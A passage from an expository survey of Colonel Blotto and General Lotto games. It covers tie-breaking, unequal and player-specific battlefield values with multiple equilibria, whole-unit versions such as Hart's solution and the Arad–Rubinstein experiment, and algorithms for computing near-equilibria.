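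The tie-breaking rule changes the value of the game only where B's payoff jumps. With two equal battlefields and $b=1/2$, B gets 0.25 if the players split ties and nothing if A wins ties. With $n$ equal battlefields and $b=1/n$, A wins everything only if it wins ties. If the players split ties, B can secure $1/n^2$ by sending its whole budget to a random battlefield, because A can't exceed $1/n$ on all $n$ battlefields.

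Ties are also the reason Bichler and Ghosh object to the general existence theorems that Perchet and colleagues and *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) rely on. A small example shows how the conditions of these theorems can fail.

Suppose there are two equal battlefields and $b=1/3$. A sends 1/3 and 2/3, while B sends everything to battlefield 1. They tie there, so A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25. If A moves a tiny amount from battlefield 2 to battlefield 1, both of its amounts exceed B's whole budget, so A wins both battlefields whatever B does. As the amount moved shrinks to zero, the allocations approach the original ones, but the payoffs stay at 1 and 0.

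One of the theorems requires that some player could then guarantee more than its limiting payoff, even if the opponent's strategy shifted slightly. This condition fails because A can't get more than 1 and B can't guarantee more than 0. The game still has an equilibrium, in which A sends one half to each battlefield. The example shows only that the theorems don't apply, so proving that an equilibrium exists requires another method.

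Bichler and Ghosh's own proof shows that the game has a value when players split ties and $b<1$, although A may only be able to get arbitrarily close to it. The proof adds small random changes to A's allocations so that A sends no single amount with positive probability. Where A would have tied at a positive amount, it now wins about half the time, which is worth the same as a tie. Where both players would have sent nothing, A now wins. The changes therefore barely lower A's payoff, whatever strategy B uses. They also make A's payoff vary continuously with B's strategy, so a minimax theorem that requires continuity for only one player completes the proof.

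### Three or more battlefields of different value

When battlefield values are unequal, the direction of the gap between the two games is clearer than its size. If no battlefield is worth more than half the total, fixed budgets can't help B, because A can still use its General Lotto strategy, which holds B to $b/2$.

If one battlefield is worth more than half the total, A can't always use that strategy, but it can send its whole budget to that battlefield and win it for certain whenever $b<1$. With battlefields worth 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B gets at most 0.4 even at $b=0.99$, compared with 0.495 in General Lotto. Equal budgets would give B 0.5 in both games.

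In *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry solved games with unequal values and unequal budgets in which every value occurs on more than $2/b$ battlefields. This is almost the same condition that Kovenock and Roberson's grouping method requires. They considered the remaining cases to be of limited practical interest, although those include every game in which some battlefield has a value that no other battlefield shares. Every game that Schwartz and colleagues solved also meets the later criterion that no battlefield be worth more than $b/2$, so B gets $b/2$.

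At the other extreme, A still wins everything if $b$ is below $1/n$, because it can outbid B everywhere regardless of the values. Just above $1/n$, the reasoning for equal battlefields carries over. B sends its whole budget to one battlefield, choosing each with probability proportional to $1/v_i$, so that every successful attack contributes the same expected value. A can match B's budget on all battlefields but one, so B gets

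$$\frac{1}{1/v_1 + 1/v_2 + \dots + 1/v_n}.$$

A can hold B to this amount by choosing the weakly defended battlefield with the same probabilities, as long as B can't exceed A's smaller amount on two battlefields at once. B can't do so if $b$ is below $2/(2n-1)$.

With the four values above, the formula applies for $b$ between 0.25 and about 0.286, and B gets 0.048. B attacks the battlefield worth 0.1 almost half the time and the one worth 0.4 only 12% of the time. In General Lotto, B would get at least 0.125 with the same budgets.

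From there up to $b=0.8$, where the General Lotto solution begins to apply, there is no general formula, and simple strategies give only rough limits. At $b=0.51$, for example, A's General Lotto strategy limits B to 0.255. B can guarantee about 0.185 by sending its whole budget to one of the three most valuable battlefields, again with probabilities proportional to $1/v_i$, since A can match 0.51 on only one of them. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* calls a full solution for unequal values and budgets a "still incomplete goal". Since then, Perchet and colleagues have solved the cases in which the General Lotto marginals fit, and Bichler and Ghosh have given an algorithm that approximates an equilibrium in the others.

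## When the players value the battlefields differently

A parliamentary seat, a market or a security target can matter more to one player than to the other. Let battlefield $i$ be worth $v_i$ to A and $w_i$ to B. Each player's values are scaled to sum to 1, which doesn't change which strategies are best for that player. If one player's values are a multiple of the other's, the common-value solution still applies, as *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games* (2021) notes.

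When the players value the battlefields differently, the game is no longer constant-sum. If A and B each win the battlefields they care about, both can get well over half of what they want.

### One ratio sorts the battlefields

Putting a price on each player's budget turned General Lotto into a set of all-pay auctions. That step looked at one player's problem at a time, so it still works. On battlefield $i$, A bids like someone with a valuation of $v_i/\lambda_A$, and B like someone with a valuation of $w_i/\lambda_B$. A has the higher valuation if

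$$\frac{v_i}{w_i} > \gamma, \qquad \text{where } \gamma = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}.$$

The ratio $\gamma$ is a cut-off. A contests the battlefields above it more strongly, and B contests the ones below it more strongly:

| | Above the cut-off | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Both players' range | 0 to $w_i/\lambda_B$ | 0 to $v_i/\lambda_A$ |
| Chance that A contests | 1 | $v_i/(\gamma w_i)$ |
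| Chance that B contests | $\gamma w_i/v_i$ | 1 |
| A's expected payoff | $v_i - \gamma w_i/2$ | $v_i^2/(2\gamma w_i)$ |
| B's expected payoff | $\gamma w_i^2/(2v_i)$ | $w_i - v_i/(2\gamma)$ |

A player who contests a battlefield draws the amount uniformly from the range.

The budgets determine $\gamma$. In an all-pay auction the average bids are in the same proportion as the valuations, so A's average spending on battlefield $i$ is $v_i/(\gamma w_i)$ times B's. Write $\beta_i$ for B's average spending there. B's spending adds up to $b$ and A's to 1, which gives

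$$\sum_i \beta_i = b, \qquad \gamma = \sum_i \beta_i \frac{v_i}{w_i}.$$

$\gamma$ is $b$ times the average of the ratios $v_i/w_i$, weighted by B's spending. When the players' values are the same, every ratio is 1, so $\gamma = b$ and the solution reduces to the earlier one.

In general B's spending itself depends on $\gamma$. It is proportional to $\gamma^2 w_i^2/v_i$ above the cut-off and to $v_i$ below it. Substituting these amounts gives

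$$\gamma^3 \sum_{\text{above}} \frac{w_i^2}{v_i} \;-\; b\gamma^2 \sum_{\text{above}} w_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{\text{below}} v_i \;-\; b \sum_{\text{below}} \frac{v_i^2}{w_i} \;=\; 0.$$

As long as $\gamma$ stays between two neighbouring ratios $v_i/w_i$, the same battlefields are above the cut-off, so the equation is a cubic with fixed coefficients. When $\gamma$ passes a ratio, one battlefield crosses the cut-off and the coefficients change, but the resulting piecewise cubic is continuous.

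Kovenock and Roberson prove that the equation always has a solution, that each solution gives exactly one set of equilibrium marginals, and that General Lotto has no other equilibria. Perchet and colleagues give an upper bound of $3n+3$ solutions, three for each of the $n+1$ intervals. One can find them all by sorting the ratios and solving one cubic per interval.

### A game with five equilibria

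In an example by Kovenock and Roberson, the budgets are equal and the battlefields fall into three groups. The players agree about a tenth of the total value and disagree 9 to 1 about the rest:

| Group | Share of battlefields | Total worth to A | Total worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's favourites | 45% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Shared | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B's favourites | 45% | 0.09 | 0.81 |

For $\gamma$ between 1 and 9, only A's favourites are above the cut-off. Multiplied by 100, the equation is

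$$\gamma^3 - 9\gamma^2 + 19\gamma - 11 = (\gamma - 1)(\gamma^2 - 8\gamma + 11) = 0,$$

with solutions 1, $4-\sqrt5 \approx 1.764$ and $4+\sqrt5 \approx 6.236$. The example looks the same with the players swapped, which turns $\gamma$ into $1/\gamma$, so 0.567 and 0.160 are solutions too. The last two columns give average spending on A's favourites, the shared battlefields and B's favourites, in that order:

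| $\gamma$ | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's spending | B's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.160 | 0.926 | 0.538 | 0.16, 0.17, 0.67 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 |
| 0.567 | 0.865 | 0.762 | 0.41, 0.45, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.26, 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 |
| 1.764 | 0.762 | 0.865 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.45, 0.41 |
| 6.236 | 0.538 | 0.926 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.16 |

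In the last row, B spends two thirds of its budget on battlefields that are worth only 0.09 to it. A spends 97% of its budget defending those battlefields and contests each of B's favourites less than 2% of the time, so B can hold its favourites with small amounts and has no better use for the rest. A can't gain by pulling back either, since moving a unit elsewhere would win A no more than it gives up. In the first row the roles are reversed.

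Several solutions arise because $\gamma$ and the players' spending reinforce each other. A higher $\gamma$ means that resources are scarcer for A relative to B. Kovenock and Roberson explain that the battlefields still above the cut-off then become more competitive, and those below it less so. B's spending moves towards A's favourites, where $v_i/w_i$ is 9, and this raises the weighted average that $\gamma$ has to match. More than one value of $\gamma$ can therefore match the average. With common values the average is fixed, so there is only one solution.

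Small changes in the values don't remove the five solutions. The left side of the equation is negative at $\gamma = 0.1$, positive at 0.3, negative at 0.8, positive at 1.5, negative at 3 and positive at 7. It varies continuously with $\gamma$, the values and the budgets, so a small enough change in the values or budgets leaves all six signs the same, and the equation still has a solution between each neighbouring pair of these points. Kovenock and Roberson conclude that multiple equilibria "should not be viewed as an anomaly".

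Larger changes can remove some of the equilibria. Cutting B's budget to 0.95 leaves three. In one of these, B gets 0.919 and A gets only 0.578, each measured by that player's own battlefield values, although B is the weaker player.

### An equilibrium payoff is no longer a guarantee

When the players value the battlefields identically, the game has a single value, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees. Here, the five equilibria have five different pairs of payoffs, so the game has no single value, and an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player's equilibrium payoff.

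The payoff A can guarantee depends on A's own battlefield values but not on B's. A's worst opponent is one who tries only to minimize A's payoff, and such an opponent in effect shares A's values. This is the common-value game, so the most A can guarantee is $1 - b/2$. By the same argument, B can guarantee $b/2$. With equal budgets, each player can guarantee one half, and anything above that depends on what the opponent does.

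In the symmetric equilibrium at $\gamma = 1$ with $n$ battlefields, A sends at most $2/n$ to each of its favourites. B could instead send exactly $2/n$ to each of A's favourites, using 0.9 of its budget, then put a tiny amount on each of its own favourites and the rest on the shared battlefields. A's payoff would fall from 0.82 to about 0.10. B would still get 0.82, because against A's strategy each unit earns B the same on every battlefield, up to the most A ever sends there. B can therefore reduce A's payoff without lowering its own, which is impossible in a constant-sum game.

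The players also have a coordination problem. If A plays its strategy from the equilibrium best for A ($\gamma = 0.160$) while B plays its strategy from the one best for B ($\gamma = 6.236$), each fights hard for the other's favourite battlefields and neglects its own. Each gets 0.40, less than the half it could have guaranteed.

### Imposing the fixed budget

The General Lotto marginals still have the form that the criterion for joint mixability covers, so no range may be longer than the player's budget. Both players have the same ranges, so B's smaller budget decides:

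$$\max_i \, \min\left(\frac{v_i}{\lambda_A}, \frac{w_i}{\lambda_B}\right) \le b.$$

Kovenock and Roberson showed that this condition is necessary, and Perchet and colleagues showed that it is also sufficient. With common values, the condition reduces to $\max_i v_i \le b/2$.

When the condition holds, the coupled strategies form an equilibrium of Colonel Blotto with the same payoffs. The earlier argument about deviations still applies because it doesn't depend on the payoffs having a constant sum.

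Each solution $\gamma$ has its own prices, so each must be checked separately. The smallest version of the five-equilibrium example has 20 battlefields, two of them shared. In that version, the longest range in any of the five equilibria is 0.5, which is within the budget of 1, so all five carry over to Colonel Blotto. Kovenock and Roberson's grouping method would need 260 battlefields for all five.

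The methods for drawing allocations carry over too. Bichler and Ghosh check every solution and, if one passes, compute an exact equilibrium in time proportional to $n \log n$, using the same line segments as before. The grid method of Perchet and colleagues slows down as the players' values differ more, because the factor $\varepsilon^{-4}$ in its running time becomes $(m/\varepsilon)^4$, where $m$ is the largest ratio between the two players' values for the same battlefield. These methods are for two players. With many players and resources that come in whole units, player-specific values make even near-equilibria hard to compute, according to *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026).

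### A test based on how far apart the values are

Perchet and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require solving for $\gamma$. It measures the distance between the two lists by the χ² divergence, a quantity from statistics:

$$\chi^2(v\,\|\,w) = \sum_i \frac{v_i^2}{w_i} - 1 = \sum_i w_i\left(\frac{v_i}{w_i} - 1\right)^2.$$

This is the average squared relative difference between the lists, with B's values as weights. It is zero only if the lists are identical, and exchanging the lists generally changes it. Every solution satisfies

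$$\frac{b}{1+\chi^2(w\,\|\,v)} \;\le\; \gamma \;\le\; b\,\big(1+\chi^2(v\,\|\,w)\big),$$

so lists that are close together leave $\gamma$ little room to differ from $b$.

Suppose that both divergences are at most $r^2$ for some $r$ below 1. Perchet and colleagues state that the marginals can then be coupled if no battlefield is worth more than $\tfrac{b}{2}(1-r)$ to B. A step in the preprint's proof drops a factor of two, however, and with the factor restored the argument supports a slightly stricter condition:

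$$\max_i w_i \le \frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1+r^2}.$$

For example, if A's value for every battlefield is within 10% of B's, it is enough that no battlefield is worth more than about $0.44b$ to B, compared with $0.5b$ when their values are equal.

The test is sufficient but far from necessary. In the five-equilibrium example, both divergences are 6.4, so the test doesn't apply, even though every solution meets the exact condition with 20 battlefields.

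### Different values can separate the two games at equal budgets

Suppose the budgets are equal and the players value five battlefields as follows:

| Battlefield | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to A | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worth to B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

If both players had A's values, or both had B's, the General Lotto marginals would fit a fixed budget, because 0.39 is less than one half. The marginals don't fit when A and B each have their own values. The only solution is then $\gamma = 1$, and each player's amount on battlefield 3 is uniform between 0 and 1.81, so it exceeds the whole budget about 45% of the time.

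Neither player has much reason to attack the other's favourite battlefields, so each can hold its own favourites with few resources. Both therefore put about 91% of their resources into the one battlefield that both want, although it is worth only a fifth of the total value to each.

Disagreement can also make the marginals fit a fixed budget when they wouldn't under common values. With equal budgets and common values of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the marginals don't fit, because 0.6 is more than half. If A keeps those values but B instead values the battlefields at 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, B hardly contests the first one. The longest range is then 0.99 of the budget, so the marginals just fit.

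When every solution $\gamma$ fails the condition, Colonel Blotto has no equilibrium with General Lotto marginals, but it may have other equilibria. Kovenock and Roberson do not settle these cases. Bichler and Ghosh's proof that Colonel Blotto has a value covers only common values.

Sometimes another equilibrium is easy to find. Suppose A and B each have a budget of 1, and A values battlefields 1 and 2 at 0.9 and 0.1, while B values them at 0.1 and 0.9. General Lotto has three solutions, but all of them involve sending more than 1 to a battlefield, which a fixed budget doesn't allow. With fixed budgets, each player can send everything to its favourite battlefield and get 0.9. To win the other battlefield as well, a player would have to send more than 1 there, and even a tie would use up the whole budget. This is not an equilibrium when budgets hold only on average, because B could hold battlefield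 2 with a tiny amount, send slightly more than 1 to battlefield 1 on almost every draw, and win nearly everything.

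## Resources that come in whole units

Soldiers and patrol cars come in whole units. If players can allocate only whole units, each has finitely many allocations, so the game always has an equilibrium by von Neumann's theorem. With divisible resources, an exact equilibrium may not exist because there is no smallest winning margin, but here the smallest margin is one unit.

Ties become common, however, and the number of allocations grows very fast. With 6 units and three battlefields, a player who sends nothing to battlefield 1 has 7 ways to divide the units between the other two. A player who sends 1 unit there has 6 ways, and so on, which makes $7+6+5+4+3+2+1 = 28$ allocations. In general, $N$ units and $n$ battlefields allow

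$$\binom{N+n-1}{n-1}$$

allocations. With 120 units and six battlefields, there are 234,531,275.

Let A have $N_A$ units and B have $N_B$, so that $b = N_B/N_A$, and let each battlefield be worth $1/n$.

### The Colonel Lotto game

In *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto games*, Hart (2008) solved the game for equal budgets using two simpler games. In the Colonel Lotto game, each player chooses a list of $n$ amounts that add up to its budget, but doesn't choose which battlefield gets which amount. A's amounts are then matched with B's at random.

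If each player has 6 units and there are three battlefields, there are only seven lists, or ways to divide the units ignoring order, and none of them is best. Comparing each amount in one list with each amount in another gives nine match-ups. The list 2-2-2 wins six of the nine against 4-1-1, 4-1-1 wins five against 3-3-0, and 3-3-0 wins six against 2-2-2.

Colonel Lotto has the same value as Colonel Blotto. If a Colonel Lotto strategy guarantees A some payoff, A can guarantee the same payoff in Colonel Blotto by drawing a list from that strategy and shuffling the amounts over the battlefields, because A's expected payoff against any allocation is then the same as in Colonel Lotto. B can do the same, and since the two guarantees add up to 1 in Colonel Lotto, they also do in Colonel Blotto. This argument requires equally valuable battlefields, because otherwise the payoff would depend on which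 battlefield received each amount.

### Average budgets over whole numbers

Picking one amount at random from a list gives a probability distribution. The list 4-2-0, for example, gives 0, 2 and 4 with equal probability. The average of any such distribution is the budget divided by $n$. Payoffs in Colonel Lotto depend only on the two players' distributions. Hart's General Lotto game lets players choose any distribution over whole numbers with that average, even if no lists produce it.

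Average budgets had already served as an approximation in a method that Beale and Heselden introduced in 1962. The method replaces Colonel Blotto with a game about the average force on each battlefield (Kaźmierowski, 2025, *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*).

Hart's solution uses two distributions, both with average $m$:

- Odd($m$) is uniform on the odd numbers $1, 3, \dots, 2m-1$.
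- Even($m$) is uniform on the even numbers $0, 2, \dots, 2m$.

If a tie counts as half a win, a player who sends $x$ units against Odd($m$) wins with probability $x/(2m)$, for $x$ up to $2m$. If $x$ is even, it beats $x/2$ of the $m$ odd numbers. If $x$ is odd, it beats $(x-1)/2$ of them and ties with one. Each unit therefore adds the same amount to the probability of winning, as it does against a uniform distribution when resources are divisible. Against Even($m$), the probability is $(x+1)/(2m+2)$, for $x$ up to $2m+1$.

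Let $a = N_A/n$ be A's average per battlefield, so B's average is $ab$. The solution depends on whether these averages are whole numbers. In the table, $m$ is a whole number, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fractions between 0 and 1, with $\beta \le \alpha$. For some rows, other optimal strategies also exist.

| A's average | B's average | A plays | B plays | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | $m$ | Odd($m$), Even($m$) or a mixture | the same | $1/2$ |
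| $m$ | below $m$ | Odd($m$) | zero with probability $1-b$, otherwise Odd($m$) or Even($m$) | $b/2$ |
| $m+\alpha$ | at most $m$ | Odd($m$) with probability $1-\alpha$, otherwise Odd($m+1$) | zero with probability $1-ab/m$, otherwise Even($m$) | $\frac{ab}{2}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{m}+\frac{\alpha}{m+1}\right)$ |
| $m+\alpha$ | $m+\beta$ | Even($m$) with probability $1-\alpha$, otherwise Odd($m+1$) | the same with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$ | $\frac12-\frac{\alpha-\beta}{2(m+1)}$ |

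When A's average is a whole number, the payoffs are the same as with divisible resources. A fractional average lowers A's payoff if B's budget is smaller. Suppose A averages 2.5 and B averages at most 2. Each of B's units wins 1/4 of a battlefield against Odd(2) and 1/6 against Odd(3). A has to use each strategy half the time, so each of B's units wins 5/24 of a battlefield on average, compared with 1/5 if A could divide its units.

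Dziubiński and Jahn used the General Lotto solution to solve all-pay auctions with whole-number bids in *Discrete Two Player All-Pay Auction with Complete Information*. If two bidders both value a prize at \$10 and bid in whole dollars, each can mix Even(4) and Odd(5) in any proportion. A bidder's average profit is \$1 when the other plays Even(4) and \$0 when the other plays Odd(5). The auction therefore has many equilibria, with average profits anywhere from \$0 to \$1, whereas with divisible bids both bidders average \$0.

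### Which distributions fit a fixed budget

A General Lotto strategy is feasible in Colonel Lotto if randomly choosing among lists of amounts, each adding up to the budget, can produce its distribution. With divisible resources, the only obstacle was that a single amount might exceed the budget. Whole units add a condition about odd and even totals.

Suppose a player has $N$ units and $m = N/n$ is a whole number. A list from Even($m$) contains only even amounts, so $N$ must be even. A list from Odd($m$) contains $n$ odd amounts, so $N$ and $n$ must be both odd or both even. Hart proved that these necessary conditions are also sufficient. At least one of them always holds, because if $N$ is odd, then $n$ must be odd too, since it divides $N$.

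With an even number of battlefields, the player can get Even($m$) by grouping them into pairs and splitting $2m$ units within each pair as $0$ and $2m$, $2$ and $2m-2$, and so on, with equal probability. With an odd number, the player pairs all but three battlefields and uses a separate table for those three. For $m = 4$, the player picks one of the lists 0-4-8, 2-6-4, 4-8-0, 0-6-6 and 2-8-2. Each list adds up to 12, and the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 each appear three times across the five lists. For Odd($m$), the player puts one unit on every battlefield and divides the rest according to Even($m-1$).

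### Six units each on three battlefields

Here the average is 2. Odd(2) isn't feasible because three odd numbers can't add up to 6. Even(2) is feasible because the player can send 0, 2 and 4 to the three battlefields in random order.

To check that this is optimal, consider an opponent who sends $x$ to a battlefield:

| Opponent sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
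| Chance of winning, with ties as half | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |

Against this strategy, an opponent who places $x$ units on a battlefield wins it with probability at most $(x+1)/6$. The opponent's three amounts add up to 6, so the opponent wins at most $(6+3)/6 = 1.5$ battlefields on average, or half of the total value. If both players use the strategy, each gets exactly half, so neither can gain by changing alone.

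Twenty-five of the 28 possible replies also win exactly half the battlefields on average. The other three put all 6 units on one battlefield, where 5 would have been enough, and win only 4/3 battlefields on average.

The average number of units per battlefield can be fractional. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* points out that Borel's 1921 note already considered 7 units on three battlefields, where the average is $2\tfrac13$. According to the last row of the solution table, players should use Even(2) two thirds of the time and Odd(3) one third of the time. They can do this by picking one of the lists 4-3-0, 4-2-1 and 5-2-0 with equal probability and shuffling it. An opponent's amount $x$ then wins with probability at most $(3x+2)/18$, so the opponent's expected total is again at most 1.5 battlefields.

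### Unequal numbers of units

Hart also solved games with budgets so close that both averages lie between the same two whole numbers. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, extended the solution to much weaker opponents. For three or more battlefields, where $\lfloor a \rfloor$ and $\lceil a \rceil$ are A's average rounded down and up, the cases are:

| B's units | Status | Example: A has 10 units on four battlefields |
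|---|---|---|
| more than $n\lfloor a \rfloor$ | solved by Hart | 9 or 10 |
| from $2(\lceil a \rceil-1)$ to $n\lfloor a \rfloor$ | solved by Dziubiński, with exceptions | 4 to 8 |
| between $\lfloor a \rfloor$ and $2(\lceil a \rceil-1)$ | no general formula | 3 |
| exactly $\lfloor a \rfloor$ | solved by Dziubiński | 2 |
| fewer than $\lfloor a \rfloor$ | A wins everything | 1 |

In the example, A has a single strategy that is optimal whenever B has between 4 and 9 units. A shuffles the list 4-3-2-1 two thirds of the time and 4-4-1-1 one third of the time. B's chances on a battlefield are then:

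| B sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, with ties as half | 0 | 4/24 | 10/24 | 14/24 | 20/24 | 24/24 |

If B sends an even number of units to a battlefield, it wins 5/24 of a battlefield per unit. If it sends an odd number, it wins 1/24 less in total than that rate would give. When B's budget $N_B$ is even, B can avoid odd amounts and win up to $5N_B/24$ battlefields. When $N_B$ is odd, B has to send an odd amount somewhere, so it wins at least 1/24 less than $5N_B/24$.

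B can reach these limits. With 6 units, it shuffles 4-2-0-0. With 5, it shuffles either 4-1-0-0 or 3-2-0-0, with equal probability. Each battlefield is worth a quarter of the total, so the payoffs are:

| B's units | B's payoff | $b/2$, the General Lotto payoff with divisible units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.141 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.208 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
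| 6 | 0.313 | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| 8 | 0.417 | 0.400 |
| 9 | 0.458 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

B's sixth unit adds 0.063 to its payoff, while its fifth and seventh add only 0.042 each.

Dziubiński handles odd budgets with a modified General Lotto game, in which B must choose an odd number with probability at least $1/n$. The change is needed because an odd budget always makes at least one of the $n$ amounts odd. When A's average is fractional, however, B's only optimal strategy in the ordinary General Lotto game uses only even numbers.

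Dziubiński shows that the strategies are feasible by writing them as tables in which each row is an allocation and all rows are equally likely. Larger tables consist of small ones, for two to five battlefields, placed side by side. The largest table has $m(m+1)$ rows, where $m = \lfloor a \rfloor$, so a table for 120 units on six battlefields has at most 420 rows.

If A's average is a whole number and $N_A$ and $n$ are both odd or both even, B gets exactly $b/2$ as long as it has at least $2a-2$ units. In terms of the budget ratio, this means

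$$b \ge \frac2n - \frac{2}{N_A}.$$

This is slightly less than the $2/n$ that B needs when resources are divisible, and the difference disappears as the number of units grows. But treating divisible resources as many small units doesn't always work, because Bichler and Ghosh found a game that no grid of equally spaced amounts approximates well, however fine the grid.

The method fails in six cases with three battlefields: 7 units against 5, 13 against 9 or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17. Dziubiński's summary also lists games with odd $n$ and an even whole-number average for A as solved, but the theorems in the main text don't cover them. In those games A can't use Odd($a$), its only optimal General Lotto strategy, and the payoff can differ from $b/2$. For example, with 6 units against 3 on three battlefields, B gets $7/27$, or about 0.259, instead of 0.25.

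The largest gap is the middle range, where B has more than $\lfloor a \rfloor$ units but fewer than $2(\lceil a \rceil-1)$. Individual games in this range can be easy to solve. With 10 units against 3 on four battlefields, A chooses 4-4-1-1 or 3-3-3-1 with equal probability and assigns the numbers to battlefields at random. B sends all 3 units to one random battlefield three quarters of the time, and otherwise sends 2 to one and 1 to another. This gives B the 0.141 in the table. Algorithms can solve much larger games, including those with battlefields of unequal value, but they don't produce a formula.

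### The Arad–Rubinstein game

In a 2012 experiment by the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, each player divided 120 troops among six equally valuable battlefields. A tie on a battlefield counted as a loss for both players, so the game isn't constant-sum. For example, if both players send 20 troops to each battlefield, neither wins any.

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* gives a simple equilibrium. Each player groups the battlefields into three pairs, draws a whole number $k$ uniformly from 0 to 40, and sends $k$ troops to one battlefield in each pair and $40-k$ to the other. Against this strategy, $x$ troops win a battlefield with probability $x/41$, for $x$ up to 41, and any troops beyond 41 are wasted. A player with 120 troops can therefore win at most $120/41$ (about 2.93) battlefields on average, and the equilibrium strategy wins exactly that many.

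Other equilibria have different payoffs. If one player uses only odd numbers (with marginals Odd(20)) and the other uses only even numbers (with marginals Even(20)), they never tie and each wins three battlefields on average. The players would need a way to agree on who uses the odd numbers.

The paper's main finding is that the game has too many equilibria to give a useful prediction. Any allocation that sends at most 40 troops to each battlefield is part of some equilibrium. One example is (31, 31, 31, 23, 2, 2), the winning entry in the experiment. Consider a version of the equilibrium in which the player splits 40 troops independently within each pair. Among its equally likely allocations are

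- (31, 9, 31, 9, 2, 38) and
- (9, 31, 17, 23, 38, 2).

The player can replace them with

- (31, 31, 31, 23, 2, 2) and
- (9, 9, 17, 9, 38, 38).

Both new allocations use 120 troops, and each battlefield gets the same two amounts as before. The marginals haven't changed, so the new strategy is also part of an equilibrium.

Few allocations can be ruled out. An allocation that uses only one or two battlefields is never a best reply, because it wins at most two, while the simple equilibrium strategy wins at least $120/41$ on average against any opponent. It is not known whether others, such as (60, 30, 30, 0, 0, 0), can be best replies. No allocation always matches or beats another, so none can be discarded as dominated. If the opponent plays a given allocation, playing the same one wins nothing, while playing any other wins at least one battlefield.

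To get a more specific prediction, the paper simulates learning. In each of 50 million rounds, both players choose a best reply to the opponent's past choices. Ignoring the order of the battlefields, there are 436,140 possible allocations, of which 11,008 remained in use at the end. The most frequent was 20 troops on every battlefield, which was also the most common choice in the experiment. Eight of the experiment's nine most common allocations, again ignoring order, were among the simulation's top 30. The exception was sending all 120 troops to one battlefield, which no equilibrium uses but which was the fourth most common choice in the experiment. The winning entry ranked 272nd in the simulation.

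## Computing near-equilibria when there is no formula

A game with whole units has finitely many allocations, so a computer can in principle solve it even when no formula exists. The standard method is linear programming, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. A chooses a probability for each of its allocations, and the program maximizes A's payoff against B's best reply. This takes one variable for each of A's allocations and one constraint for each of B's. With 120 units each and six battlefields, the program would have more than 234 million variables and the same number of constraints.

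### Choosing marginals instead of allocations

Payoffs depend only on the marginals, so A only has to choose the probability of sending each number of units to each battlefield. In the example, that is $6 \times 121 = 726$ probabilities. *From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016) used this to give the first polynomial-time algorithm for whole-unit games. The algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of units and battlefields.

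The hard part is telling which marginals fit the budget. With 6 units and three battlefields, for example, Hart's Odd(2) has the right average but isn't feasible. Ruling out all such marginals takes exponentially many linear constraints.

The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program without a full list of its constraints. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that must contain the solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The method therefore needs only a routine that finds a violated constraint whenever there is one. By a general theorem, such a routine exists if a computer can quickly solve an easier problem: given a number for every amount on every battlefield, find the allocation of exactly $N$ units whose numbers have the smallest sum.

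Dynamic programming solves this problem one battlefield at a time. Let $c_i(s)$ be the cost of sending $s$ units to battlefield $i$, and $d_i(t)$ the lowest cost of placing $t$ units on the first $i$ battlefields. Then

$$d_i(t) = \min_{0 \le s \le t} \big[ d_{i-1}(t-s) + c_i(s) \big],$$

and $d_n(N)$ is the answer. The table has only $n(N+1)$ entries, and every allocation it considers spends exactly the budget.

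The algorithm works for any values and budgets, but it is far too slow to use. Later papers estimate its running time at about $N^{12}n^4$ or $N^{13}n^{14}$ operations. For $N = 120$ units and $n = 6$ battlefields, even the lower estimate is about $10^{28}$ operations.

### A mixed strategy as a flow

Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, found a much smaller linear program by adding variables. They draw a diagram with columns numbered from 0 to $n$. A point at height $j$ in column $i$ means that the first $i$ battlefields have received $j$ units in total. An arrow from height $j$ to height $j+s$ in the next column means that the next battlefield receives $s$ units. Every allocation is a path from height 0 in column 0 to height $N$ in column $n$.

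A mixed strategy becomes a flow through this diagram, with each allocation's probability moving along its path. If a player assigns 4, 2 and 0 to three battlefields in uniformly random order, each of the six possible paths carries probability 1/6. A third of the flow is still at height 0 after the first battlefield, and it then splits equally between sending 2 and sending 4 to the second.

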